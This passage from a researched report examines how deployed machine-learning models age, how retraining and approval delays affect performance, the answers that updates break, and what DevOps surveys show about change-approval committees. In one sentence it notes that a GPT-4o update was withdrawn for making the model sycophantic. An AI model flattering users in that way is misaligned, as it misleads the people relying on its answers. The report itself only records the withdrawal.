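All these rules use past cases to predict how an update will perform. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed in cycles, with proposals that were worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. aACP-BAC approved an update in many of the runs, and final sensitivity averaged 63%, compared with 77% for a frozen model. Bad approvals are hard to define in such conditions because the same update may look bad one month and good the next.

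*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the limit on bad approvals with a limit on average loss. The method assumes a bound on how much conditions can change within a set period. The software may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty δ. A hospital might then refer the patient to a specialist, and the payment company might send a purchase to a human analyst.

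The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One always declines to predict, another approves everything, and others use repeated tests or adapt quickly to change. After each step it updates their weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × recent loss)

With λ = 1.6, roughly the value in Feng's simulations, a strategy with a loss of 0.1 gains 38% in weight relative to one with a loss of 0.3. The software blends predictions according to these weights, so a model can be partly approved.

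If the assumptions hold, average loss is guaranteed to stay at or below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. In the simulations, δ was the initial model's loss and ε was 0.6δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss up to 60% above the initial model's. It also allows individual bad approvals, as long as the average stays within the limit. However, average loss is a closer measure of net risk than a count of bad approvals is, because it counts harm from a stale model the same way as harm from a bad update.

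The best simple strategy differed between Feng's four simulated settings, but the fuller version of the combined method matched or beat the best one in every setting. Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital. A frozen model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly retraining without any test gave an average loss of 0.075, slightly better than the combined method's loss of about 0.08, but Feng considers it too risky to use. The dataset's curators had shifted the dates at random by up to a year to protect patients' privacy, which would have hidden some sudden changes. When the task was to predict ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, a frozen model's loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15, and repeated testing worked best. Feng concludes that without the option to decline, none of the strategies is necessarily safe, and neither is a frozen model.

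### Retraining under delay

Dasari tested rules for when to retrain, without an approval test. The study's 3,933 runs used a synthetic data stream and two real datasets: LUFlow, which records normal and malicious network traffic, and LendingClub, which records whether borrowers repaid their loans. Conditions changed abruptly, gradually or back and forth between two states. Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule, when recent errors passed a threshold, and when a statistical detector called ADWIN found a change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy (in per cent) after conditions began to change, for models that stayed the same between retrainings.

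| Rule | Synthetic, abrupt | Synthetic, gradual | Synthetic, recurring | LUFlow | LendingClub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 70.4 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| ADWIN detector | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 | 28.7 | 48.9 |

Never retraining was clearly the worst choice. The fixed schedule did best except when conditions went back and forth, where its disadvantage was not statistically significant. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its limited retrainings before anything had changed, while the detector tended to miss gradual change.

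The main runs included total delays of 11, 105 and 520 steps between the decision to retrain and the new model's release. On the synthetic stream, going from the shortest delay to the longest lowered the fixed schedule's accuracy by only 0.8 to 0.9 points after an abrupt or gradual change, but by 4.9 points when conditions switched every 1,000 steps. A delay of 520 steps was about a tenth of the time remaining after a single change, but half the time between switches. So the harm from a five-week approval depends heavily on how long conditions last.

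Because retrainings couldn't overlap, delay also reduced their number. With retraining scheduled every 500 steps and a delay of 520, every other retraining was skipped, so only about ten of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place. The invented payment company could face the same problem, because building, testing, committee review and rollout take it 61 days. If it plans to retrain every 30 days but can handle only one update at a time, it will complete one every 90 days. Without the committee, the process would take 26 days and the company could keep to its monthly schedule. Review can therefore make updates less frequent even if the team never chooses to hold them back.

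Delay helped the error-threshold rule. After an abrupt change, its accuracy was 49.3% with the shortest delay and 71.7% with the longest, because waiting kept it from using up all its retrainings on noise. A slow committee might also protect a team that overreacts to false alarms, but a better trigger would do so without the delay.

These delays can represent a fixed approval queue, but the retraining rules don't account for paperwork, so the results can't show whether a burdensome process leads a team to propose fewer updates. In the simulations, correct labels also arrive immediately, whereas the payment company waits weeks for them.

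Delay made no measurable difference when the model also learned a little from every new case. On the synthetic stream, accuracy under the fixed schedule was 77.0% with a delay of 3 steps and 77.2% with a delay of 2,050. None of 54 comparisons between rules, including never retraining, showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. Dasari used a simple linear model, and larger models may behave differently. A model that learns from every case changes thousands of times without anyone approving the changes, so an organisation that reviews every update couldn't use one.

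### Retraining on influenced data

Retraining can also do harm when a deployed model has changed the data it is retrained on. For example, suppose 100 intensive-care patients share a pattern of test results, and 40 of them would die without extra care. A model flags all 100, and doctors save 30 of the 40. The hospital's records now show ten deaths among the 100 patients. A model retrained on those records would estimate the risk at 10% and may stop flagging such patients. If doctors then give them less attention, deaths will rise again. To keep flagging these patients, the hospital would have to lower its alarm threshold, which would also flag more people who were never in danger.

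Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the use and retraining of predictive models with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at two US hospital systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. In another scenario, a hospital used a model for predicting kidney injury and then developed one for predicting deaths, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because the first model had already changed patients' care. When two models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. HealthDay (2023) reports that no way of updating the models preserved performance in every case. The losses in a real hospital would presumably depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works.

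The problem remains even if the hospital switches off the old model before introducing the new one. As *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains, the new model learned from patients whose care the old one had influenced, so its predictions are biased whether the hospital replaces the old model with it or simply removes the old model. The payment company could have a similar problem. Cardholders never dispute purchases that the system has blocked, and if the company records those purchases as harmless, the next model will learn to let similar ones through.

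*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examines the related case where a model's own outputs end up in its later training data. Retraining can make such a model more useful while amplifying its biases, so reviewers who check only overall performance could miss the added bias.

Ordinary approval tests may not catch the problem either, because they often use the same records. In the intensive-care example, 90 of the 100 flagged patients survived, so the old model appears to have raised 90 false alarms. A retrained model that classifies these patients as low-risk will look more accurate, and a reviewer could approve it for that reason. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for a cancer blood test, whose results would affect what patients and doctors do next. Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected, according to Mount Sinai's *What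 Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. The study also advises developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before deploying a model there.

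## Measurements of how deployed models age

Researchers choose how fast conditions change in a simulation, so finding out how fast a real model goes out of date requires leaving one unchanged and measuring its performance over time. Hospitals have supplied much of this evidence because they keep dated records of what was known about each patient at the time and what happened next.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

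A model that predicts the risk of an illness can lose discrimination, meaning it no longer gives higher scores to the people who will fall ill than to those who won't. It can also lose calibration, which happens when its probabilities stop matching how often the illness occurs.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of kidney injury for 1,000 hospital patients a year. It gives half of them a 10% risk and half a 30% risk. In the first year, 50 patients in the low-risk group and 150 in the high-risk group suffer an injury, as predicted. Five years later, better care has halved the injuries to 25 and 75. The model still predicts 200 injuries, but only 100 happen.

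The ranking has hardly changed, since the high group still has three times the risk of the low group. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had an injury scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the AUROC falls only from 0.66 to 0.64, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC might think the model was fine.

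The hospital could repair this model by halving every prediction, a small change for reviewers to check. Discrimination is harder to restore. If 100 patients in each group had suffered injuries, the total would still match the prediction, but the scores would no longer separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and rescaling them wouldn't help.

Predictions can also be too extreme without being wrong on average. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, is then below 1. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a near-100% risk for patients of whom 75% have the outcome, and a near-0% risk for patients of whom 25% do.

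### Models that nobody updated

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, found much the same pattern in real patients. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them unchanged on admissions from each of the next nine years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the models' AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. All the models overestimated the risk, and the overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports that models predicting death within 30 days of admission also kept their discrimination but lost calibration.

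Davis and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss an update would have recovered, but they advised hospitals to respond to periods of rapid decline instead of updating only once or twice a year. Responding this way would be difficult under an approval process with a fixed calendar.

A much larger gap developed in EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A fixed formula's average prediction rises only if the patients' recorded risk factors get worse, so surgeons were apparently operating on riskier patients while a smaller share of them died.

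*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in daily use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The table compares their results in testing before release, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before release, first six months, later |
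|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Calibration worsened first in the ward and sepsis systems, whose AUROC had barely changed after six months. The scan system's discrimination fell the most. Part of the initial drop may not be due to ageing, because test data collected before release can be cleaner than the data a model receives in use. Doctors who acted on the warnings may also have prevented some of the predicted outcomes.

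Kopanitsa left out systems that had been retrained during the period, so the study can't show what retraining would have recovered. It does suggest that retraining would sometimes be the wrong repair. Falling calibration was associated with missing inputs and late data, and only weakly with changes in the patients' demographics. If laboratory results now reach the model too late, the hospital may do better to fix the data feed than to train a model to work without them.

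Calibration can also worsen when nothing obvious has changed. The model in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* had an AUROC of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but its calibration slope was 0.58, even though these patients resembled the earlier ones on every predictor. With so few patients, the true slope could plausibly be between 0.45 and 0.79.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for ageing more widely by applying four standard types of model to 32 datasets on weather, airline delays, share prices and waiting times at outpatient clinics. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on a year of data up to a random date, tested it at a random later date, and divided its later error by its error at the time of training. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of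 model and dataset, even though they had avoided data with abrupt changes.

The 91% includes models that declined slowly as well as models that collapsed, so an organisation can't use it to estimate how much a delay would harm performance. Some models worked well for a year and then failed quickly. Others kept a reasonable typical error while their worst errors grew, which a team that tracked only the average could easily miss.

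### Models that stayed useful

Even in that study, some models hardly aged. On one dataset a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout, while a neural network trained on the same data began to fail after about a year. Annual retraining would have been unnecessary for the linear model and might have come too late for the neural network.

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied about 370,000 cases at two German hospitals. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at each hospital, using data up to 2017 at one and 2018 at the other, and tested them on later years up to 2021. None of the six models showed a significant change in AUROC from year to year. The kidney-injury model at one hospital, for example, had an AUROC of 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. The pandemic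 didn't cause a surge in alerts either. At another hospital, alerts from a sepsis model had more than doubled during the pandemic, and the hospital had switched it off.

Calibration did shift for delirium and sepsis, but this made no detectable difference to the models' usefulness. The researchers measured usefulness by net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients, TP the number correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged, and t the risk at which a doctor would act. Whether drift is harmful can depend on t. In the kidney example, if doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 20%, net benefit falls from 0.063 in the first year to −0.031 five years later, which is worse than treating nobody. If the treatment is mild and doctors give it at a predicted risk of 12%, net benefit is still positive after five years, at 0.017. Correcting the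 predictions would not change any decisions in this case, because the high group's true risk of 15% is still above the threshold.

Most of the study's researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a software company that develops such models. The lack of significant change also doesn't prove that performance was constant. Sepsis and delirium each affected only 1% to 2% of patients, which makes small declines hard to detect. Still, a hospital that had frozen these models for two or three years would probably have seen little decline in performance.

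Evidence conflicts on which types of model age best, so it gives organisations with slow reviews little guidance on which type to choose. In Davis and colleagues' study, regression models lost more calibration than random forests and neural networks. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical forecasting, describes a study of hospital readmissions with the opposite result. In that study, logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

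### How much retraining recovered

The clearest measurement of recovery comes from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission, and adding up these chances gives a forecast of the beds needed that day. They trained it on the first year of data, then simulated five years of use with retraining at nine intervals or not at all.

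Without retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and the average daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, more than a quarter of the roughly 38 children the hospital admitted each day. With weekly retraining, the AUROC in 2024 was 0.838 and the error was 1.8 beds. Retraining prevented about three-quarters of the decline in AUROC and all of the increase in bed error.

The next table gives the average over all five years. The last column counts the difference between weekly retraining and none as 100%.

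| Retraining interval | Average daily error, in beds | Share of avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.57 | 100% |
| One month | 2.73 | 97% |
| Two months | 2.88 | 94% |
| Three months | 3.69 | 78% |
| Six months | 3.53 | 81% |
| One year | 4.08 | 71% |
| Two years | 3.94 | 73% |
| Three years | 5.86 | 36% |
| Never | 7.69 | 0% |

Retraining monthly was not significantly worse than retraining weekly, and retraining just once a year still removed most of the avoidable error. For this hospital, a review process that allowed only annual updates would do far less damage than one that led the team to stop updating.

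The simulation included no approval delay, but the earlier formula for a model's average age gives a rough estimate of how a delay would affect it. A team that retrains monthly and waits a month for approval uses models that are 1.5 months old on average, the same as a team that retrains every three months without waiting. Computing costs little here because a full retraining takes about five minutes on the hospital's research machines. If a committee had to approve each retrained model, its reviews could easily become the main expense.

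Other studies found smaller or less certain recoveries. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports that a model of drug-resistant infections had a Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, that worsened from 0.088 in cross-validation to 0.326 on patients from 2024. Recalibration recovered half of the loss, lowering the score to 0.207. The remaining calibration error was almost exactly zero, which may mean that the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients. The original model was also trained on only 210 cases, so it may have been weaker from the start than cross-validation suggested.

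*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* tested models that predict which callers will hang up, at a centre that had reorganised its staff. Basic models trained before the reorganisation had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls, which is worse than guessing, because the callers they rated more likely to hang up were now less likely to do so. Models trained on data from after the change scored 0.72 to 0.77. Newer data was not the only remedy, since one old model reached 0.715 once the researchers gave it extra inputs about the centre's operations. The results don't show how much of the lost performance was recovered, because the old models' original scores were measured on their own training data.

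### When retraining disappoints

More frequent retraining did not always help in Perth. Retraining every three months gave a larger average error than retraining every six months, and annual retraining did slightly worse than retraining every two years. The three-month schedule had a slightly lower median error than the six-month one (2.48 beds against 2.55), but its errors varied much more, so a few very bad weeks must have raised its average. One retraining may have happened to produce a poor model, which then stayed in use until the next. Or a retraining may have come just too early to capture a sudden change, such as the wave of COVID-19 that reached Western Australia in early 2022.

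New data is often scarce just after conditions change, when the team most needs it. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a model refitted from scratch on a small recent dataset may learn chance patterns in that dataset. Keeping more old data makes the model steadier but less up to date. Vela and colleagues saw the drawback of a short training period when they trained the same neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year. Its errors varied more with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

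Retraining can also fail because the computation doesn't settle on a good solution, the model loses something it had learned, or a different random starting point produces a different model. Vela and colleagues cite such problems to explain why healthcare and other high-risk industries have preferred to avoid automatic retraining. They argue that practitioners must choose "between two evils" because skipping updates is also risky. Even successful retraining may recover little of the lost performance, as with Ozechi's card-fraud detectors.

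### Answers that an update breaks

An update can improve a model's overall score and still introduce errors on cases the old version got right, which researchers call negative flips. Users may notice these errors more than the improvements, especially if they have built something that depends on the old answers.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) counted negative flips in the kind of search software that finds documents for a language model to read. They replaced BM25, an established method that matches words, with each of three neural search models. A search counted as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared in the top ten. The table shows the results for E5, one of the three models.

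| Test questions | Successes before the update | Fixed | Broken | Fixed for each one broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, simple questions | 1,600 of 3,452 | 1,422 | 63 | 22.6 |
| Wikipedia, questions needing several facts | 6,484 of 7,405 | 745 | 156 | 4.8 |
| Finance | 306 of 648 | 165 | 38 | 4.3 |

All three replacements improved the totals on every set of questions but also broke some searches. Whether switching is beneficial overall depends on how much worse it is to break a search than to leave one unfixed. If a broken search does five times as much harm as an unfixed one, switching to E5 is clearly beneficial for the simple questions and slightly harmful for the other two sets.

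The number of broken searches also depends on what users need. When only the top passage counted, the replacements broke 8.6% to 37.5% of the searches that had worked before. On questions needing several facts, they broke 12.3% to 17.3% of previously successful searches when a search had to find every relevant passage in the top ten, compared with about 2% under the looser standard.

Small changes broke fewer searches. Adjusting one of BM25's settings broke 20 to 23 of the 1,600 simple searches that had succeeded, while the full replacements broke 63 to 97. Combining the old and new rankings also broke fewer searches, but usually reduced the net gain. For one replacement, a combined ranking cut the number of broken simple searches from 97 to 23 and the net gain from 1,177 to 873. On the questions needing several facts, however, alternating between the two rankings broke fewer searches and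 increased the net gain.

Updates to language models can also break answers that were previously correct. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of small models whose weights are public. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In one set of programming problems, the older models each solved between 121 and 296, and each update broke 17 to 40 of those solutions. The models always picked the most probable next word, so chance variation between attempts does not explain the changes. The study tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with Qwen3's optional thinking mode switched off, and updates to large commercial models may break fewer answers.

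Sheng and Lu tested several signs that could warn reviewers which answers an update will break, and found none that worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same answer helped more often. Reviewers also cannot look only at borderline cases, since *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even answers given with high confidence can flip.

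The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has discussed comparing models answer by answer to help decide when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one under the AI Act. This would reveal differences that a comparison of total scores hides, but someone would still have to judge which changes matter.

### Updates that users don't understand

Even a correct update can lead to mistakes if people have adapted to the old version. Suppose doctors have learned to halve the kidney model's scores because it predicts twice as many injuries as occur. The hospital then recalibrates the model, so a patient who would have scored 30% now correctly scores 15%. A doctor who hasn't heard about the update halves the score again, to 7.5%, and may withhold a treatment the patient needs.

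Ferrario and Hatherley call the underlying problem "update opacity", which arises when even expert users can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. Sometimes a record exists but users can't reach it in time, as when a doctor would have to read technical documentation during an emergency. Users may also have the record but be unable to use it. For example, an accurate report that an overnight retraining shifted the model's weights wouldn't help a loan officer.

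If hospitals or bank branches update a system on different schedules, copies that look the same may behave differently. Staff who move between sites might then misjudge what the system will do.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every update would not solve the problem, because it would bury important changes among trivial ones. They propose disclosing an update when it changes behaviour enough to affect how people should use the system, even if the change remains within legal limits. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of how often users misunderstand an update or what harm results. If the problem is common, each release has a drawback that the earlier formula left out, and frequent updates are less attractive than they seemed. Releasing changes in batches would interrupt users less often but give them more to relearn each time.

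### What developers' changelogs record

Users of commercial language models often learn about updates from changelogs, the lists of changes that developers publish. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the non-profit The Future Society, analyses 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. The analysts sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from widely used models, in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. They concluded that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

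These figures show how updates were classified and don't measure harm. An update could fall into the 61.1% because it added features, increased capabilities or made a model available to more people. The Future Society's examples include longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. Any of these might create new risks, but the classification doesn't show that any did. The article also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, but this happened after the study period.

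The 4.8% figure is also hard to interpret because a developer may fix a safety problem without listing it, or include the fix in a larger release that is counted as another type of update. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the analysts may have used a different total. The Future Society uses the results to argue that the depth of review should match the type of update.

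The same analysis gives a rough idea of what customers miss by staying on an old language model. Updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate than their first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. A model with fixed weights also has no information about events after its training data ends, unless it can look them up. But the benchmark gains are averages, and a company that had carefully adjusted its instructions to the first release could have gained less, or found that some of its own tasks had stopped working.

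## Surveys of software and machine-learning teams

Measurements of ageing models show the harm from updating them late, but not whether review caused the delay. The largest body of evidence on that question concerns ordinary software, and much of it comes from DORA's surveys of the people who build and run it. These surveys had received over 31,000 responses by 2019.

### How DORA measures delivery

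DORA asks people four questions about the main application they work on. Two concern speed: how often the team releases code, and how long a change takes to go live once a developer has committed it to the shared code, which DORA calls lead time. The other two concern stability: how long the team takes to restore service after an incident, and its change fail rate. Respondents pick a range for each answer, and DORA groups people whose answers are similar. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), almost 1,000 respondents fell into four groups, with these median answers:

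| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 20% | 23% | 44% | 12% |
| Releases | Several a day | Daily to weekly | Weekly to monthly | Monthly to six-monthly |
| Lead time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Time to restore service | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |
| Change fail rate | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

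Three of the four groups have the same median change fail rate, although some of these teams release several times a day and others about once a month. The elite group's average rate is significantly lower than those of the high and medium groups. The lowest range on the survey form is 0–15%, so a team that cut its failures from 14% of releases to 2% would give the same answer before and after.

The invented payment company took 51 days to get a finished candidate into full use. Its lead time would match that of the low performers, even if none of its updates ever failed.

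These measures were designed for software that visibly breaks. If a retrained fraud model began to rely on a proxy for ethnicity, the update would count as a successful change until somebody noticed. A stale model doesn't count as a failed change either, because nobody has changed it.

### What the surveys found about approval

The first large survey to cover release approval was Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, with more than 9,200 respondents from 110 countries. Puppet Labs sold automation software, and DevOps is a movement to get developers and operations staff to work more closely together, usually with frequent, automated releases. Performance was lower where someone outside the team had to approve releases, and higher where team members reviewed each other's work. Outside approval had no effect on the time to restore service and a "negligible" effect on reducing failed changes.

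Forsgren, Humble and Kim, three of that report's contributors, later wrote *Accelerate*, a book based on the surveys from 2014 to 2017. It compares four arrangements: outside approval of every change, approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*, they report that outside approval was correlated with worse lead times, release frequency and restore times, but not with the change fail rate. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance, according to a line quoted in mattorb's *Book Thoughts and Notes Accelerate*.

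The 2019 survey covered formal approval of "significant changes" by a board or senior manager. Respondents whose organisations required this approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. If half of the respondents worked under such a process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other respondents, so most teams with formal approval would still be in the three better groups. The link between approval and performance was statistically significant at the 5% level, while most links in DORA's model were significant at the much stricter 0.1% level.

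The 2019 result links outside approval of significant changes to poor performance, while the book reports no correlation for high-risk changes. These findings are hard to reconcile because both concern outside approval for the changes that matter most. Retraining a fraud model would probably count as both significant and high-risk, so the results conflict on the case most similar to approval by a model review committee.

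Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers. DORA recommends explaining the process better even when organisations can't replace it. But its definition of a clear process includes confidence that changes will get through "in a timely manner". People with quick approvals would naturally report more such confidence, and quick approvals also shorten lead time.

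### Slower, no safer, or worse than nothing

All three publications link outside approval to slow delivery. Part of this link follows from the definition of lead time, which includes any wait for a committee. The lower release frequency is more informative because, in the earlier model, a fixed delay gave a team no reason to release less often, but a more burdensome review did. Practitioners describe the same response. A list of approval problems from IT Revolution, the publishing company that Kim founded, includes large batches, along with long queues, crowded meetings and overused freezes.

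The evidence on failed changes is weaker. Puppet Labs found no practice that correlated strongly with the change fail rate, not even automated testing or version control. It seems more likely that the question was too crude to detect a difference than that none of these practices prevents failures. If the question was too crude, the missing correlation with outside approval is little evidence about whether approval prevents failures. However, Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers some independent support from the research firm's own survey, in which sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate.

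Larger batches could also hide a benefit of committee review. Suppose a committee halves the chance that any single change fails, from 2% to 1%, but the team starts releasing ten changes at a time instead of five. The change fail rate stays at about 10% of releases, even though half as many changes are faulty.

Forsgren and her co-authors conclude that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". The surveys don't support this as a statement about risk. In 2014 the researchers removed the change fail rate from their performance score because it did not correlate with the other three measures, so a team could score well however many of its releases failed. If teams without approval are faster and fail about as often, they have better delivery performance by this measure. But the surveys did not measure how much harm each failure caused, and teams that can do without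 approval may work on software whose failures do little harm. A team building a shopping app can learn from this comparison, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to abolish its committee.

In 2019, DORA measured how formal the approval process was and how well people understood it, but did not repeat the comparison with having no approval process. The research in the book did include a group with no approval process. Forrester overlooks this group when arguing that the research only compares centralised with decentralised approval and doesn't test whether teams need a change process. Forrester's own survey still gives a reason for caution, because effective change management had some of the strongest correlations with good availability in the study. However, respondents judged for themselves what was effective, and people whose systems rarely fail may credit their process.

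### Self-reports and troubled organisations

The same person usually describes the approval process and estimates how often releases fail. An engineer frustrated with a committee may remember delivery as worse than it was. Differences in record-keeping could also bias the answers, because a team whose committee demands a report on every incident has a fuller count of failures than a team without such a committee would.

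DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that they probably came from organisations familiar with DevOps, whose supporters tend to favour light approval processes. The 2019 report's 3% margin of error would apply to a random sample, which DORA didn't have. *Inside Look at State of DevOps Report*, an article about the 2015 edition, complained that the series was "a bit of a black box" about its statistics. The 2014 and 2019 reports don't state how large a difference in failures had to be for the surveys to detect it.

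A more serious problem is that each survey questions people only once, so it can't show whether approval or trouble came first. Organisations often add approvals after something goes wrong. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 teams are troubled and would see 30% of their releases fail without a committee, while the other 800 would see 10% fail. A committee cuts failures by a quarter in any team that has one, but 60% of the troubled teams have one, compared with only 20% of the others. The average failure rate is therefore about 14% for teams with a committee and 12% for teams without one, which could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that committees cause failures.

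| | Teams with a committee | Their fail rate | Teams without | Their fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 120 | 22.5% | 80 | 30% |
| Other | 160 | 7.5% | 640 | 10% |
| All | 280 | 13.9% | 720 | 12.2% |

In the example, teams with committees have more failures on average, even though every committee prevents failures. Researchers using DORA's form would miss this benefit even if they separated troubled teams from the others, because with or without a committee, troubled teams' failure rates fall in the form's 16–30% range and the other teams' rates fall in its 0–15% range.

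DORA responds to some of these objections. It says researchers have to use surveys because companies won't sacrifice profits to join a control group. It also checks that answers to related questions are consistent, though people can answer consistently and still misremember their failures. DORA found that industry had no significant effect on performance except in retail, and concludes that regulated organisations can perform well too. However, only about 5% of the 2019 respondents, roughly 50 people, worked in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, which is too few to show much about approval there.

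DORA agrees that troubled organisations often add approvals after failures. It argues that these approvals lead to larger batches, which fail more often and prompt still more approvals. The 2019 report states that the data support this chain from approvals to failures, but gives no figures. If the cycle exists, troubled teams would have more approvals partly because of their earlier failures, and removing a committee would help less than the 2.6 figure suggests. DORA's staff also report seeing large improvements within months when companies changed their processes. Before-and-after data from those companies would be better evidence than the survey, but the report includes none.

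DORA's guidance on approvals still relies on the 2019 results. It now advises organisations to record how long changes wait for outside approval, and what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need manual approval. These records would avoid some of the problems of relying on people's memory.

Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, produced with CircleCI, agrees with DORA's earlier survey. It links effective change management to automated testing and less rigid, less manual approval. It has a similar weakness, because firms with skilled engineers may find it easier both to automate and to avoid failures. Puppet and CircleCI also both sell automation.

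### Strong change control in Visible Ops

Gene Kim had earlier helped make the case for strict change control. With Kevin Behr and George Spafford, he wrote *The Visible Ops Handbook*, based on studies of successful IT organisations. According to Mission Critical Magazine's *Automated Change Management in the Data Center*, these organisations believed "the only acceptable number of unauthorized changes is zero". In *A Checklist for Process Improvement Metrics That Matter*, Kim (2007) wrote that high performers set consequences for people who deliberately made unauthorised changes. Kim recommended controlling change as a simple way to reduce unplanned work.

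Visible Ops and *Accelerate* mostly measured different things, although their findings sound like opposites and Kim and Humble presented the DevOps surveys as a continuation of the Visible Ops research in Continuous Delivery's *The Science Behind the 2013 Puppet Labs DevOps Survey Of Practice* (2013). Visible Ops examined whether anyone could change a system without authorisation, whereas *Accelerate* compared who gave the authorisation. If a colleague must approve every change and software blocks everything else, a team could have no unauthorised changes and no committee. Another team could have a committee and still let engineers alter live systems at night without telling it. The second team would do badly by the Visible Ops standard despite its heavier review.

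The Visible Ops evidence comes from listing what successful organisations have in common, which doesn't show whether unsuccessful ones do the same things. Kim was also chief technology officer of Tripwire, which sold software for detecting changes to computer systems, so the advice suited the company's business.

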